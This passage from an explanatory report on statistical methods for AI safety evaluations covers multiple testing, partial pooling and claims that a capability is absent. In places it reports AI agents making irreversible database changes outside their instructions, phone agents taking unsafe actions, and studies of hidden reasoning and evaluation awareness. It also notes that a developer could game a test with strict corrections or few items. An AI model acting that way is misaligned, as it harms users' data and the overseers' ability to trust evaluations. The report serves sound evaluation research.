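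This argument is right for a task the evaluator chose in advance. If a regulator asks before the evaluation whether the system can write a particular exploit, the other 39 tasks are irrelevant. The argument is weaker when the results determine which task the report discusses. Readers then see a selection of the significant results, and the error rate of the average test doesn't measure how often the selected results are wrong.

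If a developer delays release whenever any task is significant, the chance of a needless delay is the chance of at least one false alarm. For the invented suite at a true rate of 5%, the two-successes rule would cause a delay 60% of the time, even if the results were called 40 separate claims.

Drug regulators ask researchers to plan for this problem. TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, describes how a trial can divide its 5% error rate among several hypotheses. It also describes a case that raises no concern, in which researchers define the primary variables in advance and declare all the secondary ones only supportive. A safety evaluator could likewise make the suite average the primary result and treat the individual tasks as leads to follow up.

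Without a plan, it is hard to say which tests belong in the same family. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studies whether different cues in a prompt change models' refusals, in English and several Indian languages. It applies Holm's procedure separately to 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. Treating all 48 tests as one family would halve that threshold. Separate families are reasonable when each addresses a different question, but an evaluator who chooses the families after seeing the p-values can often choose them so that a favoured result counts as significant.

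According to *evalci*, the correction must also cover comparisons the researcher made but did not report. Its example ranks nine models and highlights the eight adjacent pairs, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. For a safety suite, that means counting the tasks, scorers and prompt variants the evaluator tried and dropped.

Much safety testing is exploratory, so nobody can list every hypothesis in advance. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) argues that such work needs mild, flexible methods that let researchers choose hypotheses after seeing the data, which standard corrections generally don't allow. Evaluators can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and retest the interesting ones on new data.

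### Does correcting for many tests hide dangers?

Corrections are designed to prevent false alarms, but in a safety evaluation a miss is often the more serious error. With five items per task, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of successes needed for significance from two to three. The chance of detecting a true rate of 20% on a given task then falls from 26% to 6%. A developer who prefers not to find anything could choose a strict correction and present it as good statistical practice.

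*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in tests for reasoning that models do not show. On a set of mathematics problems, the detection rate was between 84% and 91% before correction. Applying Holm's procedure to 63 tests together lowered it to between 65% and 84%, while Benjamini-Hochberg left it unchanged. The paper warns that a non-significant result after correction does not show that an effect is practically zero. An evaluator should therefore never use such a result as the evidence that an effect is absent.

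Dropping the correction would reduce misses, but 60% of harmless suites would then produce a false alarm. It is better to use a lenient rule to decide what to investigate and a strict one to decide what to claim. Suppose the evaluator flags every task with two or more successes, runs 20 new items on each flagged task, and confirms the problem if at least four of the new items succeed.

| Procedure | Any false alarm in 40 tasks at 5% | Detects one task at 20% | Detects one task at 80% |
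|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes, no correction | 60% | 26% | 99% |
| Bonferroni (three successes) | 4.5% | 6% | 94% |
| Two successes, then 20 new items | 1.4% | 15% | 99% |

The two-stage procedure has fewer false alarms than Bonferroni and more than twice its power to detect a rate of 20%. If every task has a rate of 5%, the procedure needs only 18 extra items on average. In outcome B it would need about 210, but the total of 40 successes would already have shown that the problem was widespread.

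It would still miss a single task with a rate of 20% about 85% of the time, mostly because the first five items don't flag it. Removing a correction can't fix that weakness, because no correction caused it. The evaluator needs more items in each task or a way to share information across tasks, such as partial pooling.

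## Combining estimates across tasks with hierarchical models

Five items provide little information about a task's success rate, but the results on the other 39 tasks provide some more. If nearly all of those tasks have rates close to 5%, four successes out of five are probably partly luck. The evaluator could estimate a rate closer to the observed 80% if the other tasks' rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A hierarchical model formalizes this reasoning by estimating each task's rate and the spread of rates across tasks together.

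### One rate, separate rates or something between

The simplest way to combine tasks is to assume they all have the same rate. For outcome C, this gives an estimate of 5% for every task, including the one with four successes. The assumption is right for outcome B, but it hides any real difference between tasks. The opposite approach is to estimate each task's rate from its own five items, so the task with four successes gets 80%.

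*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on four sets of attacks against two small language models, with 25 attempts at each prompt. On one set, the single rate was 31% with an interval from 31% to 31%, because the calculation treated every attempt as independent. The ordinary interval was 22% to 40%.

Estimating each rate separately also inflated the average. On a set of attacks that succeeded about 4% of the time, the separate estimates averaged 7%, because the analysis used a uniform prior for each prompt, which pulls every rate towards 50%. The pull is much stronger with only five items per task, and the same method would put the average for outcome C at 18% instead of 5%.

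Llewellyn and colleagues propose an alternative that groups prompts with similar wording and gives each group one rate. It predicted held-out results with 4% to 73% less error. However, it pools completely within groups and not at all between them, so it still needs a fair amount of data in each group.

Partial pooling estimates each task's rate as a compromise between its own data and the average of all tasks. The data help determine how far each estimate moves toward that average.

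### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model from the section on single tasks becomes hierarchical when the prior describes the population of tasks. For task *t*, with *y* successes in *n* items and a true rate θₜ:

*y* ~ Binomial(*n*, θₜ)

θₜ ~ Beta(α, β)

The population's mean rate is α/(α + β). The sum α + β measures how alike the tasks are, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). After seeing the data, the evaluator's distribution for θₜ is Beta(α + *y*, β + *n* − *y*), with a mean of

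(α + *y*) / (α + β + *n*)

The population therefore has the same weight as α + β extra items. Suppose the population mean is 5% and α + β = 10, so that α = 0.5 and β = 9.5. The task with four successes then has an estimated rate of 4.5/15, or 30%. Its own data get a third of the weight (5 of 15) and the population mean gets the rest.

| Method | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
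| One rate for all tasks | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.6 points |
| Separate rates | 80% | 20% | 0% | 9.3 points |
| Partial pooling | 30% | 10% | 3.3% | 5.4 points |

The last column shows the root-mean-square error across tasks, assuming their true rates follow this beta distribution and the evaluator knows its mean and spread. Partial pooling has about 40% less error than separate estimates.

Shrinkage can also help when the assumed distribution of true values is wrong. Maruyama and Matsuda (2024), in *Minimaxity under the half-Cauchy prior*, proved that a shrinkage method for normally distributed measurements is minimax for seven or more groups. Its total expected squared error is therefore never larger than that of separate estimates, whatever the true values are. But this guarantee covers only the total, so the error for any one group can be much larger than if that group were estimated separately.

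### When the outlier is the danger

Suppose the unusual task in outcome C has a true success rate of 80%. Partial pooling would estimate it at 30% on average, 50 points too low. Even five successes out of five would give an estimate of only 37%. A developer who acts only when a task's estimated rate reaches 50% would therefore never act on a five-item task under this model.

This happens because, in a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, only about one task in 20 million has a true rate above 80%. Under the model, most of the four successes are therefore due to luck. That conclusion would be sensible if the tasks were interchangeable, but a safety suite often includes a few tasks that test a quite different skill from the rest.

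The estimate's 95% credible interval, about 10% to 55%, is still entirely above the 5% rate of concern. Its lower limit is close to the 11% lower limit of the interval that corrected for picking the worst of 40 tasks. Partial pooling therefore preserves the evidence that this task's rate is above 5%, but it badly understates how far above 5% the rate could be.

One remedy is to assume a population with heavier tails, which makes extreme tasks less surprising. For example, the evaluator could assume that 97.5% of tasks have a rate of 3% and that the rest could have any rate from 0% to 100%. The task with four successes almost certainly belongs to the second group, so its estimate is 71%. A task with one success gets 3.8% and a task with none gets 3.1%. The estimate for the extreme task hardly depends on how rare such tasks are. If only one task in 1,000 belonged to the second group, it would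 still be 70%.

The evaluator should choose the shape of the population distribution before seeing the results, because that choice moves this estimate from 30% to 71%. A report should also give each task's raw count beside its pooled estimate. A reader who sees "4 of 5, pooled estimate 30%" can spot the outlier and judge whether it should have been discounted.

The best remedy is to run new items on that task. If 16 of 20 new items succeeded, the rate from those items alone would be 80%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 56% to 94%. With all 25 results included, the beta-binomial model would still give only 59%. The new items are enough for a claim about this task, so the evaluator no longer needs to use data from other tasks. Someone should also read the successful answers to rule out a faulty scorer.

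### Mixed models at NIST

A generalized linear mixed model does similar work but describes rates by their log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. In a simple version for a safety suite,

log-odds of success = system's ability + task effect + item effect

The model is "mixed" because it treats the system's ability as a fixed quantity but the task and item effects as random draws from populations. Evaluators estimate the spread of each population, as they do α + β in the beta-binomial model. They can also add other terms, such as one for the amount of reasoning a system may use.

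NIST applied such mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It reports that the mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than either method that did not use regression. Keller and colleagues also found in simulations that mixed models could estimate generalized accuracy correctly with less uncertainty than existing methods.

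The estimated item effects are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for these models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty for AI. Experts usually decide which items in a safety suite count as hard, but their judgment may be a poor guide to which items an AI system will fail.

NIST's data were much richer than those from a typical safety suite. When 22 systems answer the same question, their answers show how hard the question is. The invented suite has one system and one attempt per item, so a mixed model could not separate an item's difficulty from chance, though it could still estimate the variation between tasks. The model also assumes a shape for the distribution of item effects, but NIST points out that fitting the model provides some ways to check such assumptions.

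Averaging log-odds across tasks can understate the average success rate when successes are rare. Suppose the tasks' log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The typical task has a success rate of 1.8%, but the average rate across tasks is 6.8%, because a few tasks have much higher rates. A developer who reported 1.8% would appear to be well below the 5% rate of concern, even though the average is above it. Evaluators who use log-odds should convert each task's log-odds to a success rate before averaging.

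### HiBayES and its examples

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's package, fits mixed models with Bayesian priors. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on three problems.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the items gives 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model gives an overall estimate midway between the coding and reasoning rates. Both estimates are valid, but pooling weights every item equally while the hierarchical model weights the two domains equally, so a report needs to state which it uses.

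The second example compared two models on four benchmarks and found the same differences as ordinary *t*-tests. This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of items.

The third example is the low-data one. Four models attempted GAIA's 165 items, with about ten attempts per item for each model and setting. On most items, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which allows for this pattern, fitted the data better than a binomial model. By its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium items but not on hard ones.

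Here, "fewer than 20 data points" describes only the ten attempts in each cell. The full data set has 11,650 results, so the estimate for each cell could borrow from thousands of results in other cells. A suite with 200 results in total has far less to borrow from. None of the three examples measures coverage on data with a known true rate.

Their rule of treating two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely within the other's is risky in small suites. If two models each succeed on one item out of five, their intervals are identical and more than 50 percentage points wide. An evaluator following the rule would call the models equivalent even though one could easily be several times as capable as the other. To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator should instead check whether the interval for the difference between the models lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

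### Estimating how much tasks differ

The worked example assumed that α + β = 10, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate this sum. In outcome B, the successes vary no more between tasks than chance would produce, so the best estimate of the between-task variance is zero and every task's estimated rate is 20%. That estimate is correct here, even for the 13 tasks without successes.

Outcome C is harder because the estimate again depends on one task. With the population mean held at 5%, the best-fitting value of α + β is about 4.2, but a 95% likelihood interval runs from about 1 to 34.

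| α + β | Intraclass correlation | Estimate for 4 of 5 | Estimate for 0 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 68% | 0.8% |
| 2.7 | 0.27 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 4.2 | 0.19 | 46% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 34 | 0.03 | 15% | 4.4% |

The second row uses the intraclass correlation of 0.27 estimated for outcome C in the section on noise. The data from forty tasks are therefore compatible with estimates from 15% to 68% for the most important task. If the evaluator picks the best-fitting value for the spread and treats it as known, the resulting interval leaves out this uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis includes it by giving the spread a prior and averaging over its plausible values.

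That prior then matters a great deal. In its first example, HiBayES gives the standard deviation between domains, in log-odds, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. The two domains differed by about 1.8, and thousands of items were enough to overcome the prior, but five items per task would not be. If the typical task has a rate of 5% and the standard deviation is 0.1, the task with four successes gets an estimate of about 5%, so the outlier disappears. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the scale that HiBayES uses for GAIA's items, the estimate is about 12%.

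Statisticians in other fields have studied which priors to use. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) says the prior for the spread needs special care when there are few studies. It cites a recommendation to put most of the probability on small to large differences and only a little on larger ones. It describes two families of priors, the half-normal and the half-*t*, of which the half-normal gives less weight to extreme spreads.

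*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends the half-Cauchy, a half-*t* distribution with a very heavy tail. It finds that the inverse-gamma prior, an older default, can distort estimates especially badly when most groups have no effect and a few have a large one, as in outcome C. A half-Cauchy prior allows the spread to be large but doesn't change the shape of the task population, so an evaluator worried about outliers may also need a heavy-tailed population.

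A prior can even produce the conclusion. In the three-task example from the section on the bootstrap, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* used a hierarchical model to detect a true difference that the bootstrap had missed, with an interval of −2.1 to −0.3 points for model A minus model B. But most of the estimated difference came from the priors, which carried as much weight as about 4,000 items per task for each model and were centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B. With equally strong priors centred on 50% for both, the interval would be about −1.0 to 0.7 points, which includes zero.

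The evaluator can guard against this by repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors and reporting the range of answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this in by combining partial pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a set of priors instead of a single one. The range would be wide for the unusual task in outcome C, which would be a good reason to run more items.

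### Checking the model

Most hierarchical models have no exact solution, so software draws thousands of random samples from the posterior distribution. The first check is whether the sampling worked. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running several separate chains of samples, confirming that they agree, and looking for divergences, which are warnings that the software could not explore part of the distribution.

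Pilditch compared a hierarchical beta-binomial model with one that uses normally distributed log-odds. The two models' estimates were almost equally accurate, even though the simulated data came from a beta-binomial process. But the beta-binomial model produced at least 120 times as many divergences during sampling, and in some cases its thousands of samples carried only as much information as seven independent ones. So the log-odds model is the safer default when an evaluator fits the whole hierarchy by sampling.

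The evaluator next checks whether the fitted model could have produced the data by simulating many suites from it and comparing them with the real one on features that matter for the claim, such as the highest number of successes on any task. With α + β = 4.2, about 20% of simulated suites contain a task with four or more successes. The model also predicts about two tasks with two or three successes, while outcome C has none, which would happen 12% of the time under the model. Neither result rules the model out. Passing such a check is weak evidence for the model in a suite this small, because 40 tasks with five items each are not enough to tell whether the population has one smooth spread of rates or two distinct groups.

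The evaluator can also compare statistical models by how well they predict held-out data. Luettgau and colleagues approximate this with a score called WAIC. Such scores depend mainly on accuracy across the bulk of the data, so the model with the best score can still give a very inaccurate estimate for the one unusual task.

A model can fit the data and still produce intervals for the wrong quantity. Pilditch attributes the low coverage in the simulation (80% instead of 94%) to limited samples and an indirect estimate of the population average. The second reason may explain nearly all of the shortfall. The intervals describe the average rate of the sampled items, but the simulation compared them with the average of the population those items came from. With ten attempts per item and the simulated spread, ignoring the variation from sampling items would cut coverage to about 82%. This is again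 the difference between benchmark and generalized accuracy. More attempts per item would make the coverage worse.

When every item had a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%, none of the intervals contained that rate. At 0%, this error is safe for an absence claim because the whole interval lies above the true rate. But Pilditch warns that shrinkage can also make intervals miss the true rate too often when it is close to 0%.

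### A trial of AI help for novices in biology

A prominent safety study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), used partial pooling. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, with 77 using leading language models as well as the internet and 76 using only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

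The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Each person either completed a task or did not, so people here are the equivalent of items in an evaluation suite.

The preregistered primary outcome was completing the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.76.

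The trial found no significant increase in completing the sequence, but this does not show that AI gave no help. The interval allows for anything from a 76% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase, and an increase that large would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

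The results on individual tasks looked more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, all except assembling DNA. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value for that difference was 0.025. The researchers did not correct for testing four separate tasks, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125.

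After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models and used cross-validation to choose one. The chosen model partially pooled the effect of AI across all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The primary result has the same upper limit by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities.

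The pooled estimate supports a more useful conclusion than the primary result does. AI probably helped a little with tasks like these, and an increase of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely. The estimate isn't strong enough for a presence claim, because the interval includes 1 and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. The upper limit also depends on the model's prior for how much AI's effect varies between tasks, because five tasks provide little information about that variation.

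For the three central tasks together, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine people completed all three, so the estimate relied heavily on results from individual tasks. All four models gave similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks. Someone worried about misuse may care most about the hardest step, and partial pooling pulls the estimate for that step towards those for easier steps.

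Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got through the steps of four of the tasks. In separate models for each task, the probability that AI helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96%. Counting partial progress gets more information from each participant without assuming that the tasks are similar.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. A pooled estimate applies to new tasks drawn from the same population, but not to newer AI systems.

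## Concluding that a capability or behaviour is absent

The trial of novices in biology showed how far a non-significant result can be from ruling out a real effect. A small or noisy study rarely reaches significance even when the effect is real, so a developer who preferred to find no effect could run fewer items.

Outcome C has the same problem. Its ten successes in 200 items gave a p-value of 0.55 in a test for a rate above 5%, but they are also compatible with a true rate of about 8%. An evaluator can't conclude from them that the rate is above 5% or that it is below 5%.

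Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) handle a null result well in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no significant relationship between models' scores on three agent-safety benchmarks and their success on ordinary tasks. But with about 19 models, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so they decline to conclude that the safety scores are unrelated to task success.

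### Reversing the null hypothesis

To support an absence claim, the evaluator swaps the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the rate is at or above the margin, and the evaluator claims absence only if the data reject it. The size of this test is the chance of claiming absence when the rate is exactly at the margin, so a 5% test limits misses instead of false alarms. Running fewer items makes the claim harder to support, which gives the developer a reason to run more.

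Only the upper limit matters here, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% error on that side. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes on *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit after a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026) traces in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 200 items, the rule and the exact formula both give 1.5%. (The 1.8% in the discussion of the bootstrap came from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error on each side.) For five items, the rule gives 60% and the exact formula gives 45%, so small tasks need the exact formula.

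For a margin of 5%, 59 independent items without a success are enough. An evaluator can also plan to tolerate a few successes, but this requires more items.

| Successes allowed | Items needed for a 5% margin | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The last column shows the test's power. A true rate of 1% is well below the margin, but a system with that rate would fail the 59-item test almost half the time. A developer who expects a low but non-zero rate should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of items.

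The evaluator has to choose the row in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans to test 59 items but extends the test to 93 after seeing one success. Either rule alone would pass a system with a true rate of exactly 5% at most 5% of the time, but this combination would pass it 7.5% of the time.

It is much harder to show that every task has a rate below 5% than to show that the average does. Each of the 40 tasks would need its own 59 clean items, or 2,360 in total. No correction for multiple testing is necessary, because the evaluator makes the claim only if all 40 tests reject their null hypotheses. But a system with a rate of 0.1% on every task would have only a 9% chance of producing no successes across all 2,360 items. Counting the clean tasks cannot replace testing each one, as outcome B showed.

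### Claims that nothing has changed

Developers also claim that a new model is no different from the last one, or that an update did not change some behaviour. Testing either claim requires an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the two rates differ by at least a chosen margin in either direction, and the evaluator tests each direction at the 5% level. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

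Suppose the margin is 5 points, the two versions attempt the same independent items, and they disagree on 10% of them. Even if the observed difference is zero, the interval fits within the margins only with at least 109 items. If the versions have the same true score, the interval will fit about 45% of the time with 200 items and 80% of the time with about 343. An ordinary test for a difference would find nothing significant in most of these comparisons, and a careless evaluator would report that the versions are the same.

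### Outcome A and a correlation nobody can measure

Outcome A has no successes in 200 items, which would support the 5% claim if the items were independent. But they come from 40 tasks, so the upper limit depends on how strongly results within a task are correlated. The table gives this limit for several intraclass correlations, calculated in two ways. One puts the effective sample size into the formula for independent items. The other uses the beta-binomial model, which Kaur prefers because an effective sample size only roughly approximates a real count.

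| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | Upper limit from it | Upper limit, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 111 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The absence claim fails under the first method once the correlation exceeds about 0.6, and under the second once it exceeds about 0.79. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from outcome A, so they have to borrow a value, such as Qiu's 0.034 or 0.74. The claim holds under both methods at 0.034, but at 0.74 the upper limit is 5.8% under the first and 4.6% under the second. The verdict then depends on a modelling choice that most readers of a safety report would not notice.

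The last row does not rely on a correlation value borrowed from elsewhere. Forty clean tasks are at least as informative as 40 clean items, however strongly the items within a task agree, so 7.2% is a valid upper limit provided the tasks are independent draws from the same population. If the developer adds only 19 new tasks with one item each and the model succeeds on none of them, there are 59 clean tasks, and the limit falls below 5% whatever the correlation is.

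### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit gives the rates that the data rule out. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief that a system is dangerous, and answers with a likelihood ratio. It compares two hypotheses: that the rate is some worrying value *p*, or that it is a fraction *r* of that value. After *n* independent items without a failure (here, a harmful output), the ratio is

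((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))^*n*

A smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. With *r* = 0.5 and 520 items (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests), a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, because both of these lower rates would usually produce a clean result.

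How small the ratio must be depends on how much worse a wrongful release would be than a needless delay. Under Kaur's rule, an evaluator who starts from even odds and considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad needs a clean result to be at least 100 times as likely under the safer hypothesis as under the worrying one. For outcome A, with a worrying rate of 5% and a safer rate of 2.5%, it is 180 times as likely if the items are independent, but less than 6 times as likely if the effective sample size is 67. In the second case, the data would still pass the 5% significance test, with an upper limit of 4.4%, but would fall far short of the required factor of 100.

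Turning the formula around gives the lowest rate at which a suite of feasible size can provide a required amount of evidence. If the required ratio is τ and the largest feasible suite has *N* items, that rate is approximately

−ln(τ) / (*N*(1 − *r*))

With *r* = 0.5, 100,000 items can't shift the odds even twofold for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, or a hundredfold for harms rarer than about 1 in 11,000. Comparing *p* with a rate of zero instead of half of *p* only halves these rates. Developers can't show the absence of a catastrophic harm that might occur once in a million requests by running prompts until one fails, and Kaur argues that such cases need other kinds of evidence.

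Kaur then compared eight published suites with these requirements. The next table gives the chance that a system with a given true rate would still produce a clean result, and the number of items needed to meet two standards of evidence.

| True rate | Clean on 520 items | Clean on 2,100 items | Items to keep that chance below 5% | Items for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 | 458 |
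| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 items. Seven are big enough to keep false assurance below 5% at a rate of 1%, but none is big enough to do so at 0.1%. Kaur uses this result to argue against both people who treat a clean benchmark as proof of safety and people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

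Kaur calculated the audit's figures from each suite's size and an assumed rate, without running the suites. Even a clean result on XSTest or SafetyBench could not support a claim about harmful output, because XSTest measures refusals of safe requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures also assume that prompts are independent. If a suite's prompts fall into clusters of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each cluster, its effective size is about 29% of its nominal size.

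### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur finds that whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the worrying rate. For 520 items and *r* = 0.5, the two are equally strong at a rate of 0.133%, and the clean result is stronger at higher rates. The table converts Kaur's figures into likelihood ratios, and the row for 0.2% applies the same formulas.

| Worrying rate | No failures in 520 | Exactly one failure in 520 |
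|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times likelier if safer | 6.8 times likelier if safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times likelier if safer | 1.8 times likelier if safer |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times likelier if safer | 1.2 times likelier if riskier |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times likelier if safer | 1.5 times likelier if riskier |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times likelier if safer | 1.9 times likelier if riskier |

Kaur's main example is the first row, where the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure (on a logarithmic scale). But in that row the failure is also evidence of safety. A system with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 and one with a 0.5% rate about two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Because this range is narrow, a developer should not cite the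 finding as a reason to discount a failure.

The comparison also applies only to rates. One reproducible success is enough to show that a system can produce a dangerous output, and without one the question remains unsettled however many attempts fail.

### One attempt at each item

Many suites run each item once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested how often a single run would miss a problem that repeated runs reveal. Khurdi gave AI agents 20 customer service and IT management jobs, each with access to a simulated company's database. A program compared the database before and after each run, and counted damage when the agent had made an irreversible change outside its instructions. The protocol repeated each item 8 to 32 times per model, and the nine models made 2,128 runs in total.

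No model damaged the database on every run of any item, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. In the four models used to develop the test, 13 model-item pairs caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have shown no damage 80% of the time. In three further models that Khurdi had set aside for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%. This figure is based on only five pairs, below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance, and it falls to 49.4% if pairs with more damage get more weight. Khurdi reports it as a description, not as confirmation.

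The 80% is probably too low for these items, because the calculation included a development pair only if it caused damage at least once in eight runs. Every included pair therefore had a measured rate of at least 12.5%, and a pair with a true rate of 5% would have been left out two times in three. The figure also doesn't describe how agents behave on ordinary work, because Khurdi wrote the items to produce damage on some runs and not others.

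The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one item, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss that damage 84% of the time, and about 18 runs would bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi concludes that audits before deployment cannot certify agents. That is right about clearing a particular item with a single run, but too strong for an average rate. One clean attempt at each of 59 independent items shows that the average rate is below 5%, even though it clears none of the items individually.

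Khurdi treats the study's own null results with the same caution. None of the five damaging pairs in the confirmation models failed every time, but with so few pairs, the upper limit on the share that would do so is still 45%. In the development data, the estimated correlation was negative, so it was set to exactly zero, with a p-value of 1. Khurdi says the 13 pairs were too few to reveal a difference and does not conclude that there was none. An evaluator who borrows a correlation for outcome A should be just as wary of a published zero.

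### What no interval includes

Every limit so far assumes that, if the system had the capability or tendency, a success would have occurred and the scorer would have recorded it. This assumption can fail in several ways without widening the interval.

A system may fail an evaluation because of weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. To check for this, Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. If it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model, so a high success rate against dangerous models doesn't by itself make a campaign informative. A campaign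 in which each prompt builds on the last counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results that serve as a positive control. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated computer network, but two later OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Without the later results, a reader couldn't have told whether Sol lacked the skill or the network was impossible to break into. The control still doesn't show that the setup brought out Sol's best performance, and a few failed attempts can't rule out a substantial success rate. Ten failures in ten attempts, for example, would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

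Refusals can also hide a capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one model with different safeguards. In one test, an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. An evaluator with access only to the updated version would have recorded no successes, which is evidence about the safeguards, not about what the model knows. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, the right one for claims about capability.

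In tests of behaviour, a system can seem safe when it is merely incompetent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight phone-operating agents on 700 moments where the next action mattered for safety, such as when a payment screen appeared. They recorded whether the agent took a safe action, took an unsafe one or did nothing relevant.

| Agent | No harm done | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing relevant |
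|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |

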